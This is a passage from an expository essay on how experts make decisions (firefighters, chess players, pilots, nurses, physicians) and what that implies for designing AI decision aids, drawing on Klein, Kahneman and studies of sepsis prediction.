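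The computer scientist Tim Miller has revived this idea for modern AI. Most AI aids recommend an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and leave the person to accept or reject it. Miller thinks this takes control away from people and doesn't suit the way they reach decisions. He proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person considers possible explanations or actions and the program supplies evidence for and against each, including those it would not have recommended. This is close to the Navy's evidence panel without the verdict.

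Suppose the lieutenant could have asked his helmet program about a kitchen fire. It might have listed the flames in the kitchen as evidence for one, and the heat of the living room and the fact that water had not put the fire out as evidence against. He would probably have doubted sooner that it was a kitchen fire. But he couldn't have asked about a basement fire, because he didn't know there was a basement. To help, the program would have had to raise that possibility itself, and a program that chooses which possibilities to raise is partway back to making recommendations.

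*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to airline pilots diverting to another airport. In one scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg airport when a flight is an hour away, and an aid recommends Hanover. A pilot who reasons backward from the recommendation checks the runway, weather and fuel, finds nothing wrong, and agrees. A pilot who reasons forward starts from the facts. Hamburg has closed, so every other aircraft bound for it also needs somewhere to land, and many will choose Hanover. Hanover did fill up in the real event on which the scenario is based. The aid in the scenario has no information about traffic, and nothing in its recommendation would remind the pilot to consider other aircraft.

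Zhang and colleagues call their alternative process-oriented support. They reason that planning for a diversion begins long before the emergency, because good pilots keep a plan B in mind throughout a flight. Their system therefore highlights possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, while everything is still normal. When something goes wrong, the pilot selects the type of emergency and the highlights change to match. After an engine failure, for example, the system may highlight a crosswind that was harmless with two engines. The researchers compared this support with recommendations in a study of 32 professional pilots.

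They also describe two medical examples. One program guides pathologists to parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without showing the probability it assigns to each. Its designers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so that a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged areas can be fairly sure that the rest is clear. The other example is a redesign of a sepsis tool that currently sounds an alert when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. The new design would suggest the laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, which would help doctors while they are still unsure.

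All of these designs withhold or play down an answer that the machine may well have. That is hard to defend when the machine is much better than the expert. Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed very hard cases far more often than physicians did, and patients could die if doctors saw only a list of evidence in such cases. Miller's approach makes most sense when the expert has relevant information that the program lacks, as the pilot does about the traffic, or when nobody has established that the program's answers are better.

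### AI in a command post

Armies are now adopting systems that do much more of the interpretation than the Navy's display did. In *Fighting with Data*, a study published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI affects command mainly by changing who does which part of the thinking, and less by increasing speed. Staff officers used to collect reports and piece them together by hand. AI systems now sort the data, spot anomalies and propose explanations, while people judge what the results mean, weigh the risks and decide.

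Pfaff imagines a program that flags a group of enemy armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers in the operations centre suggest that the group could be a feint, or could be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They set the program to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and it revises its analysis as the evidence arrives. In terms of the data/frame theory, the program detects something unexpected in the data, and the soldiers propose frames that might explain it.

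The study also argues against judging such systems by results alone. Somebody can check a program's identification of a tank by looking at the image, but nobody can know in advance whether a battle plan it proposes will work, and even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good. A failed plan may have been the best available, and a successful one may have rested on a meaningless pattern in the data. With enough similar battles these accidents would average out, but no army fights enough of them. Pfaff instead proposes judging how well the people and machines together fit their surroundings, by asking whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, produce plausible explanations, and improve with feedback.

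This is recognisably the sensemaking standard, but the division of labour creates a problem. If the machine both selects the anomalies and drafts the explanations, it provides both the anchors and the frame. An officer choosing between two well-written explanations may never think of a third. Sieck and colleagues, in Klein's group, saw a version of this problem when the tools were much simpler. They accepted that software could usefully condense large amounts of data for intelligence analysts, but not that it could pass on understanding directly, because analysts would still interpret the summary through their own frame. They wanted tools that help analysts question and clarify the view they already have.

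The many people in a command post may also each have a different frame. In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) argues that research on human-centred AI has paid too little attention to pressure, moral dilemmas and social dynamics, and calls for systems that help groups interpret events together. The Navy's teams had a milder version of this problem. Officers who could see the same readings had less need to ask each other for them.

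### Measuring understanding, and what it costs

Counting correct diagnoses is much easier than measuring how well somebody understands a situation. One approach is to have people rate whether an aid's output would help. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that builds on the Navy's research, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had raters score 240 answers from language models to problems such as deciding whether an approaching object is a ship. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the raters' agreement was 0.10 on whether an answer supported comprehension and 0.23 on whether it gave the reader something to act on. Both figures are low, so a developer who relied on ratings like these would learn little about whether an aid improves understanding.

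Testing the person who uses an aid works better than collecting opinions about the aid. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots' awareness of their surroundings, developed a method in which researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions, such as whether a particular aircraft is climbing. They can check the answers against the simulator's data, whereas the Navy's researchers relied on a panel's opinion of which contacts mattered most. The drawback is that someone can know every altitude and still misread what an aircraft is doing.

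A test of sensemaking itself has to include some scenarios in which the early facts suggest the wrong explanation. Researchers can then add contrary evidence bit by bit and record when each participant begins to doubt that explanation and when they find a better one. An aid that supports sensemaking should shorten both times. Other scenarios need a correct first impression, to check that the aid doesn't simply make people doubt everything. Researchers also have to check separately whether better understanding leads to better decisions, because it may come a few seconds too late.

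The time this kind of aid takes to use is the most serious practical objection to it. Naval officers said the evidence panel helped substantially with conflicting data when they had time to use it, and they found mostly textual displays harder to use than graphical ones. The captain of the *Vincennes*, who had only minutes to decide during a gun battle, could have taken in an upward arrow but probably not three columns of evidence.

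Designers can save some of this time by giving help before the emergency, as Zhang and colleagues do for pilots. Fire crews have less warning, but they can still get help on the drive to the fire. If the lieutenant had learned on the way, from the building records in his helmet program, that the house had a basement, he would have walked in with a different idea of where a fire could be, without losing any time on that floor.

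## Do experts really decide by recognition?

An aid that copies an expert's reasoning, or supports an expert's understanding, is only as good as the description of how experts decide. Much of that description goes back to interviews with 26 fire officers in 1985. Klein and colleagues wrote that the officers' accounts had given them new hypotheses, but that they were not presenting the data as firm evidence for their model.

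### The fire study in numbers

The researchers contacted ten fire departments, and seven took part. Some departments let them approach any officer, while others chose the officers. The 26 officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and all had at least 12. Each described an incident that had tested them as a commander, usually from the past year. The researchers looked for incidents that were recent, dangerous or unusual, or that had disappointing outcomes. They collected 32 incidents, counting one enormous fire at an oil pumping station as three.

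These incidents contained 156 decision points. The officers estimated that they had made 132 of these decisions in less than a minute each. The researchers sorted the decisions by whether the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do, consciously compared two or more options, or had to devise something new.

| How the officer decided | Pumping station | All other incidents | Total |
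|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised what to do | 10 (45.5%) | 117 (87.3%) | 127 (81.4%) |
| Compared options | 8 (36.4%) | 10 (7.5%) | 18 (11.5%) |
| Devised something new | 4 (18.2%) | 7 (5.2%) | 11 (7.1%) |

Elsewhere the study puts the number of comparisons at 16, not 18, but both figures are below 12%.

When officers did compare options, they usually chose based on a single consideration. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. The firefighter could climb what was left of them or use a hand ladder, and the officer chose the ladder because it was safer. Another, dealing with a gas leak, decided against breaking into an empty house because he worried that the public saw firefighters as "ax-wielding morons".

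Half of the ten comparisons outside the pumping station took less than a minute, so a short deadline doesn't by itself prevent an expert from weighing two options. But the researchers found no comparisons among the 39 decisions where a life was in immediate danger. Officers recognised what to do in 37 of those cases and devised something new in the other two.

The fire at the pumping station was unlike anything the firefighters had seen, so they had no similar experience to draw on. A huge oil tank ruptured and caught fire in the middle of winter, and companies from six small towns arrived to find no water supply and flames more than 50 feet high. They struggled for two days, then stopped on the third to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. The fire burned for a week, and they contained it largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and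 saw at once what to do.

This fits the recognition-primed model, which applies only to people who have something to recognise. But the commanders at the pumping station also had days instead of minutes to decide, and they nearly always deliberated as a group. The study can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effects of extra time and group discussion.

### What counts as a decision

The 81% depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a decision point, because they included moments when only the interviewer had thought of an alternative. Officers identified more than one option at 28 of the 156 points, and they compared options at 16 of those 28 (57%). So the study supports the claim that experienced officers seldom think of a second option. It gives much less support to the claim that they won't compare options once they have two in mind, as they would when an aid displays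 a list.

The recognition category also has loose boundaries. The researchers had planned a separate category for following rules, such as "if the roof is about to collapse, get out". They dropped it because the skill lay in knowing that the roof was about to collapse, and they couldn't distinguish applying the rule from recognising the situation. They also counted three cases as recognition in which an officer remembered a particular earlier event. One of these officers saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, recalled another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back.

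A second member of the team read and criticised each analysis, and the two lead investigators then went over it again. But nobody measured how often two people would agree when coding the same interview independently. This matters because the coders had to infer a good deal, including how much time pressure an officer had been under. However, the researchers had begun by expecting commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare those, which they already considered a radical idea. If this expectation had biased the coding, they should have found more comparisons than they did.

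Later studies by Klein's group and others found the same general pattern but very different percentages. In his own summary, Klein reports that recognition accounted for between 50% and 95% of experienced people's decisions in studies of tank platoon leaders, firefighters, design engineers and military planners. He also reports that officers on the Navy's Aegis cruisers compared options less than 5% of the time. The 50% to 95% range is too wide for a designer to rely on any one number, and at its low end half of the decisions involved something other than recognition.

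### Memory, hindsight and cameras

The most familiar criticism of the interviews is that people often don't know how they reached a decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this, citing laboratory experiments in which people were largely unaware of what had influenced their answers. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers what they noticed at each moment, never simply why they acted. They added that officers who were pressed about other options insisted they hadn't considered any.

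That is a good answer to the suspicion that officers told the interviewers what they wanted to hear, but a weaker one to the problem of hindsight. An officer who knows how the fire ended may remember the successful action as the obvious one and forget an alternative he or she briefly considered. Several details in the account of the house fire where the lieutenant ordered his crew out had already changed from one published version to the next.

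Officers also can't report comparisons they make unconsciously. They may weigh several actions but be aware only of the one they choose. This hardly matters to the designer of a display, since the officer experiences a single option either way. It matters more to someone who wants a program to follow the same steps as the expert, because the interviews describe only the steps that experts notice.

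Some researchers have not relied on memory alone. Klein cites a study that used videotapes of flight crews handling malfunctions in a simulator, and simulated exercises with British Army officers and US Navy technicians. Participants rarely compared options in these studies too. In Britain, Cohen-Hatton and colleagues (2015) used helmet cameras to study fire service incident commanders at work. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) cites that research as evidence that responders rarely compare alternatives systematically.

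Video records the order of events regardless of how the commander later remembers them. But a commander who silently considers two doors and picks one looks the same on film as a commander who thought of only one. Kern and colleagues are trying to learn more by recording responders' heart rates and where they look during virtual reality emergencies. If a commander's eyes moved back and forth between two doors, that would suggest, but not prove, that the commander was comparing them.

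### First ideas in chess and handball

Researchers can test one prediction of the recognition-primed model without relying on anyone's memory. If experts can safely act on the first option they think of, that option should usually be good.

In 1995 Klein and three colleagues gave chess positions to 16 skilled players, who thought aloud while looking for a move. The researchers recorded the first move each player mentioned, even if the player later chose another. For four of the positions, a panel of grandmasters had already awarded points to the moves they considered playable. Only 20 of the 124 legal moves had earned points, so a player choosing at random would have named a playable move about one time in six. The first move mentioned was playable in 41 of 64 cases, or nearly two in three.

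This is strong evidence that skilled people don't generate options at random and then sort through them. But more than a third of the players' first ideas earned no points from the grandmasters. The experiment also tested only whether first ideas are good, not whether players would have acted on them without considering others.

*Take The First* (2003), Johnson and Raab's study of handball players, proposed that in a familiar but loosely defined situation, the best options tend to come to mind first, so a player who keeps thinking mostly adds worse ones. In their experiment, strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions. A follow-up with 54 handball players, *When to blink and when to think*, found that those who preferred to rely on intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But experts were also more intuitive than the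 other players, so the intuitive players may have chosen better because they were more skilled.

More options are not always a bad sign. In an experiment on anticipating what would happen next, Murphy et al. found that experts thought of more relevant possibilities than novices and fewer irrelevant ones. Listing many options went with worse performance when people watched video, which showed body posture, but not when they watched an animation and had only the context to work from. Keeping several possibilities in mind may help when there is less to recognise.

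Because chess players are rated, researchers can see how the pattern changes with skill. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested 34 players, including grandmasters. Players often chose the first move they thought of, and the quality of their ideas declined from the first to the third. Time pressure worsened the moves of the weaker groups but not those of the strongest group.

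Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with 92 players who were less skilled but still experienced, and the advantage of the first idea largely disappeared (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*). Each player had 15 seconds to name a move, another 45 seconds to add alternatives, and then four minutes to make a final choice. Players kept their first move only 37.3% of the time. On average the first move was slightly better than the later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stronger players in this group listed more alternatives, although the researchers had predicted fewer.

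In Raab and colleagues' study, experts rated the players' moves 2.32 on average under time pressure and 2.93 when the players had time to think, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The difference was largest in tactical positions, where a player has to calculate an immediate threat. These figures make it hard to accept without qualification the study's conclusion that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones. The players knew the game well, but they were not yet good enough to safely stop at their first idea.

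### What more time adds

Even strong chess players can often improve on a good first idea. Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes to think about each position, then compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that better players had better first moves, but that in complex positions players at all levels tended to improve with further thought. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variation in the players' skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2%. If chess expertise consisted only of recognising good moves, the final move should not have distinguished strong players from weaker ones any better than the first.

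Chassy and colleagues point out that those first moves were not necessarily snap reactions, because players typically spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose anything. For evidence about time pressure, they cite a 1988 experiment that compared games at about five seconds a move with games at about two minutes a move. Masters played about as well at the faster speed, while moderately good club players got worse.

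In their own experiment, Chassy and colleagues showed 63 strong players, 17 of them world-class, positions for five seconds each and asked who was ahead and by how much. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in the players' errors, so five seconds can be enough to reveal a great deal of expertise, even among strong players. But players at every level judged crowded positions less accurately than simple ones, which suggests that recognition itself takes longer when there is more to take in.

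*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, a much larger study by Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, analysed tournament chess games move by move. According to Silicon Canals, it used more than 215,000 moves by professionals and left out each player's first 15, which often come from memorised preparation. The longer a player spent on a move, the less likely it was to match the first choice of a powerful chess program, even after the researchers allowed for how hard the position was for the program and how much time the player had left. This does not necessarily mean that thinking longer made the moves worse.

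*Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* (Neuroscience News) draws the wrong conclusion from this. Players decide when to stop thinking, and they think longest when no good move has occurred to them. Sunde suggests that a long pause reflects how difficult the position seems to that player. In the same data, players with more total time available made better moves. Russek et al. (2025) also found that players spend longer on positions where extra calculation is more useful. A slow move is therefore mostly a sign that recognition has failed, and forcing the player to hurry would probably make the move worse.

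### Which experts the researchers studied

Fire officers have no equivalent of a chess rating, which is based on wins and losses. Klein and colleagues selected officers with long service and studied how they decided, not whether they decided correctly. They noticed some errors of judgment but didn't interview a comparison group of novices, or of experienced officers with poor records. Recognition might therefore be how all experienced officers decide, including those with poor records.

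Officers who badly misread fires may also have left the service or died before anyone could interview them. That would make quick recognition look safer than it is. It wouldn't necessarily change the finding that officers rarely compare options, since those officers may have decided the same way.

Naturalistic researchers often choose experts by their reputation among colleagues, which can make the argument circular. If people call an officer an expert because he or she decides quickly and confidently, a study of such officers will find that experts decide quickly and confidently. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, prefer to define expertise by superior performance that a person can reproduce, and they warn against treating a style of reasoning as the standard. Kahneman and Klein accept peer judgment only when colleagues agree and evidence shows that their opinion reflects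 real success. They think peer judgment is good enough to tell highly competent people from mediocre ones with equally long careers.

The choice of incidents is easier to defend. The researchers asked for hard cases, in which officers should have had more trouble choosing than usual, and still found few comparisons. Ordinary fires would probably have involved even fewer.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

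A designer can reasonably assume that a highly skilled person with only seconds to act in a familiar situation will have one option in mind and act on it if it seems workable. The fire study, the chess experiments and the handball experiment all support this, and they don't share the same weaknesses. The assumption is a poor one for people who are merely experienced, like Raab and colleagues' chess players.

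Those seconds usually don't include the time spent working out what is going on. Klein and colleagues admitted that they had timed only the choice of action, although in many cases sizing up the fire was the most important part of the decision. An officer who chose in ten seconds may have spent several minutes walking around the building first. An aid too slow to help with the choice could still be fast enough to help during the walk.

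Experts often improve on their first idea if they have a few minutes, especially when the situation is complex or the answer depends on calculation. An aid should therefore not lock in an expert's first reaction as the final decision. Unusual hesitation may be a useful sign that an expert doesn't recognise the situation, as when a commander who normally decides at once says nothing for a minute. That inference comes from chess, though, and still needs testing at real incidents, where a commander may simply be waiting for a radio report.

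The case against comparing options mostly disappears when people have hours or days to decide. Klein himself expects people to compare options when they have ample time or need the best option rather than just a workable one. He gives the example of the Denver police using a formal comparison to choose a new type of bullet that would satisfy both officers and citizens. The commanders at the pumping station also had time to compare options, but doing so was of limited use because they didn't know how any option would affect the fire.

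## When expert intuition can be trusted

The fire study found that experienced officers usually act on the first idea that comes to mind, but the researchers didn't check how often that idea was right. Anyone designing an aid for such officers needs to know this, because an aid will do harm if it overrules good hunches and add nothing if it defers to bad ones. In their 2009 article, Kahneman and Klein agreed on when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

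Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. On this account, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as anyone who notices that a friend looks tired. Neither may be able to name the cue. But a correct hunch is just luck unless there is a cue and the person has had a chance to learn what it means.

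### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

The validity of an environment is how reliably the cues available in a task are related to what happens next. A burning building very probably gives some early sign before it collapses, and so does a baby before it shows symptoms of infection. Share prices are different because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict a price, and the price would have moved. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust a fire commander's intuition about a building more than a trader's intuition about a share.

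People can't always tell beforehand how valid an environment is. Nobody knew how Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political and economic forecasts would turn out when he began it, but fifteen years later it was clear that highly educated, experienced experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts. They ask how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could know.

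An environment can be valid and still uncertain, as poker is, and Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category. A single outcome, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about a commander's judgement.

Valid cues are useless to someone who hasn't learned them. Learning them takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. How much practice varies widely. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing anywhere near thousands of them. A firefighter in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding on its steel may be surrounded by valid cues but has had no opportunity to learn what they mean. The commanders at the burning pumping station had the same problem.

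Even people with plenty of practice can fail to learn. Baseball scouts watched players for years, yet often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to how a player looked. Kahneman and Klein call their conditions necessary for skilled intuition and add that talent matters too. Expertise can develop in a task that meets these conditions, but someone still has to check whether it has.

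It is circular to call an environment valid because experts do well in it, and then to trust the experts because the environment is valid. An independent test is to see how well a formula fitted to past cases predicts the outcome, as in the lens model. If it predicts well, valid cues exist, but if it predicts badly, the environment may be unpredictable or the records may omit what the expert can see and hear.

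### The typhoid doctor

Feedback can be fast, clear and misleading. Robin Hogarth calls environments with such feedback "wicked", and his best example is a physician of the early 20th century who often had hunches that particular patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

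This doctor would have passed most tests of expertise. His predictions came true, and a program trained on the ward's records would have learned that his suspicion was an excellent predictor of typhoid. Recording his accuracy more carefully would not have revealed that he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands. To find that out, someone had to leave a few of the suspected patients alone, or have the doctor wash his hands, and see whether the patients still developed typhoid.

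In emergency work, too, acting on a judgement can make it harder to learn whether the judgement was right. If a medic decides that a casualty can't survive and moves on to someone else, the casualty's death seems to confirm the decision, although treatment might have prevented it. An AI aid trained on such cases would also underestimate the chances of survival. Similarly, a fire officer who pulls a crew out of a building can't learn whether the floor would have held under their weight.

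### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein argue that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions can be trusted, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. In the well-known puzzle they use as an illustration, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities get it wrong, as do about 90% at some less selective ones, although checking the answer takes seconds.

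Confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, and much less on how good it is. Several weak reports that repeat each other can therefore make a person very sure. For example, a commander might hear from three crews that the fire is in the kitchen. If all three looked through the same window, the second and third reports add almost no evidence, but the commander will probably feel much more certain after hearing them.

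The experts Klein studies seem less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studies, perhaps because they run personal risks when they are wrong. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually decline to answer questions outside their area and know who could answer them better. Experts can also be good at noticing unusual cases. Some physicians, for example, realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis.

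Noticing that a situation is strange is a different skill from knowing whether one's own hunch is sound. The strangeness is in the situation, where an expert can learn to detect it, but the source of the hunch is hidden. The lieutenant in the house fire felt that the fire was behaving oddly, and that feeling deserved more trust than his earlier belief that it was an ordinary kitchen fire, even though he could have given better reasons for the belief.

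### Skill at one task and not the next

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which professions develop expertise. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

| What the evidence showed | Professions |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
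| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Expertise in some activities and not in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau then looked for features of the work that set the successful professions apart. He found predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, much as Kahneman and Klein did later. He also found that experts do better when the thing they are judging doesn't change. Fires and sick patients change, unlike soil and grain, so emergency work is at a disadvantage even where its cues are good.

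The nurses, physicians and auditors show the weakness of sorting experts by profession, because the same person can be skilled at some professional tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced.

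Neither professionals nor onlookers can easily tell where a professional's skill ends. Professionals often get good feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones, and the confidence they gain from short-term judgements carries over to long-term ones. An emergency physician could be excellent at recognising who is seriously ill but poor at predicting who will be alive in a month, and feel equally sure about both.

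### Where Kahneman and Klein still differ

Kahneman and Klein say their sharpest remaining differences are emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoys stories about formal procedures that fail. Klein still recoils from the word "bias".

Kahneman and Klein both think that most intuitive judgements are skilled and successful. Their one substantive disagreement is about how common the exceptions are, and each is relying on a hunch. Their careers probably explain the difference. Klein has mostly studied people who do the same job repeatedly and sometimes meet an unfamiliar case. Kahneman has been more interested in people who know a subject well and use that knowledge for a purpose it doesn't suit, such as a psychotherapist making a long-term prediction about a patient.

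When professionals refuse to use a formal decision aid, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees a reason to doubt the aid. The conditions they both set for trusting intuition can help settle particular cases. If nurses reject a warning system in a task where they have valid cues and prompt feedback, their objection is evidence against the system. It is much weaker evidence if they have never learned how their own predictions turned out.

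Klein's premortem appeals both to people who trust expert intuition and to people who doubt it. A team that has just made a plan imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and the members spend two minutes writing down why. This uses what the experts know and makes it easier for them to voice doubts. It suits a team that has a few minutes before committing to a plan, but not a fire officer already inside a burning building.

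### Nurses and newborn babies

Neonatal nursing meets the conditions well. Infections cause early changes in a baby, nurses see many babies, and a blood test or the baby's condition soon shows whether a suspicion was right. A 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter examined nurses who spotted infections before blood tests did, partly from cues that had not been published. Kahneman and Klein report that Crandall and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used the findings to create a training programme.

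That makes it unlikely the cues were just one ward's beliefs. But interviews about infections that nurses caught don't show how often nurses worried about a healthy baby or missed a sick one. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, asked about all three kinds of case. The study was about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection of newborns, especially underweight ones, that killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it.

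The early signs include a swelling abdomen, undigested milk left in the stomach and traces of blood in the stool. Almost every baby in intensive care shows one of these at some point, usually for a harmless reason. The nurses had learned to look for combinations and to compare each baby with its own history:

- One or two of the early bowel signs made them slightly suspicious, and they began watching for more.
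- If two or more bowel signs came together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- A hard or discoloured abdomen, or obvious blood in the stool, made them call a doctor immediately.

Nursing textbooks of the time mostly listed the signs without separating the early ones from the late ones. A new nurse who relied on such a list would have either worried about nearly every baby or waited too long.

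Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to assess babies differently from the five with less experience, but found few differences. Five nurses are too few for a firm conclusion, and all five had worked in nursing for at least two years. If the finding holds, two years of frequent cases and clear feedback may be enough to learn this skill. The study didn't measure either group's accuracy, because the nurses chose which cases to describe.

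### Sepsis in the first 15 minutes

Stronger evidence comes from *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack et al., 2024), which recorded physicians' hunches before anyone knew the outcome. The study covered critically ill patients at a city emergency department and excluded patients with injuries, transfers from other hospitals and cases where the diagnosis was obvious. Fifteen minutes after a patient arrived, the physician rated from 0 to 100 how likely the patient was to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The rating recorded the physician's gestalt, an overall impression formed without a scoring rule.

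The study covered 2,484 encounters and 59 physicians. In 275 of the encounters, or 11%, the patient left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis. The researchers compared the physicians' marks with four standard scores and a machine learning model, using the data available at the same moment:

| Method | AUC at 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| Physician's gestalt | 0.90 |
| Machine learning model | 0.84 |
| SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA (standard scores) | 0.67 each |
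| MEWS (standard score) | 0.66 |

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of sepsis patients that a method flags against the share of other patients it flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

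This study had 275 × 2,209 such pairs, or about 607,000. The physicians' marks ordered about 547,000 of them correctly, the model ordered about 510,000 correctly, and the better standard scores ordered about 407,000 correctly.

A high AUC doesn't mean most alarms are correct. Suppose a hospital sets a threshold at which the physicians catch 80% of the sepsis cases and wrongly flag 15% of the other patients, which is about what an AUC of 0.90 allows. They would flag 220 patients with sepsis and 331 without it, so 60% of the alarms would be false. AUC measures only how well a method ranks patients, so someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each early treatment.

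The physicians outperformed the standard scores by a large margin and the model by a smaller but still clear one, most likely because they could see the patient. After 15 minutes, the record holds a few measurements, while the physician has noticed the patient's colour, breathing and manner, and perhaps talked to a relative. These valid cues are missing from the data. The results were not meaningfully different at 60 minutes, when the record holds more.

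The study may overstate how well the physicians did, because it used the discharge diagnosis as the correct answer. A physician who suspects sepsis orders tests for it and writes the suspicion down, which may make doctors who take over the patient more likely to reach the same diagnosis. This would be a mild version of the typhoid doctor's error, and it would have helped the model less. It probably can't explain the whole gap between 0.90 and 0.67.

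### Physicians against a model, with the opposite result

A Dutch study found the opposite. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 1,244 patients who had come to one hospital's emergency department with sepsis. The model and four physicians specialising in acute internal medicine then predicted which of 100 other patients would die within 31 days.

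The model identified 92% of the patients who died, compared with 72% for the physicians, and was about as good as they were at recognising those who survived. Its AUC was 0.85 and the physicians' was 0.74. Only 13 of the 100 patients died, so the model's 92% was 12 out of 13, and one more miss would have lowered it to 85%. The difference in AUC was statistically significant in only some of the comparisons with the physicians.

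| | Knack and colleagues | van Doorn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this patient have sepsis? | Will this patient with sepsis die within 31 days? |
| What the physicians had | The patient in front of them | A simulated electronic record of a past case |
| Data for the model | What the record held after 15 minutes | Laboratory and clinical data from the first two hours |
| Physicians | 59 | 4 |
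| Physicians' AUC | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Model's AUC | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The two models scored about the same, although on different tasks, while the physicians' scores differed much more. In the Dutch study, the physicians saw only a record, so they lost their main advantage, which is access to cues that the researchers hadn't collected. The comparison resembled Goldberg's, in which clinicians and formulas also worked from the same data. The physicians also agreed only moderately with each other, so some of their errors probably came from inconsistency.

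Predicting deaths was also harder to learn. An emergency physician often finds out within hours whether a patient has an infection, but the physician who made the first assessment may never learn of a death three weeks later, on another ward or at home. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, one would expect physicians to be better at recognising sepsis than at predicting deaths from it.

Either explanation could be right, because the studies differ in both respects and in several others. To separate them, researchers could ask the same physicians to answer both questions at the bedside, and ask a matched group to answer them from the record. Both models are much simpler than current AI systems, which can read a nurse's free-text notes and might soon use video of the patient. The physicians' advantage in the first 15 minutes could shrink as more of what they see gets into the data.

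### An aid that reads nurses' worry

Another way to get an expert's cues into the data is to record what the expert does in response to them. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) point out that nurses often rely on intuition rather than routine measurements to recognise that a patient is getting worse. Some warning scores therefore include nurses' reports of how worried they are, but this gives nurses another form to fill in.

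A system called CONCERN infers nurses' worry about a patient from records they already keep. On a ward where policy requires a set of vital signs every six hours, a nurse who takes them every two hours probably has a reason. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives another example, in which a nurse withholds a scheduled drug, metoprolol, because a patient's heart rate has fallen from its usual 90 beats a minute to about 60. A rate of 60 would not trigger most alarms, but withholding the drug shows that the nurse thought the rate was too low for this patient.

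*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's design. The model tracks how often nurses take measurements, add comments, write notes and withhold drugs, and whether they do so at unusual times of day. It also identifies topics in their notes, such as chest pain or a general concern. For vital signs, it uses the number of entries rather than the readings.

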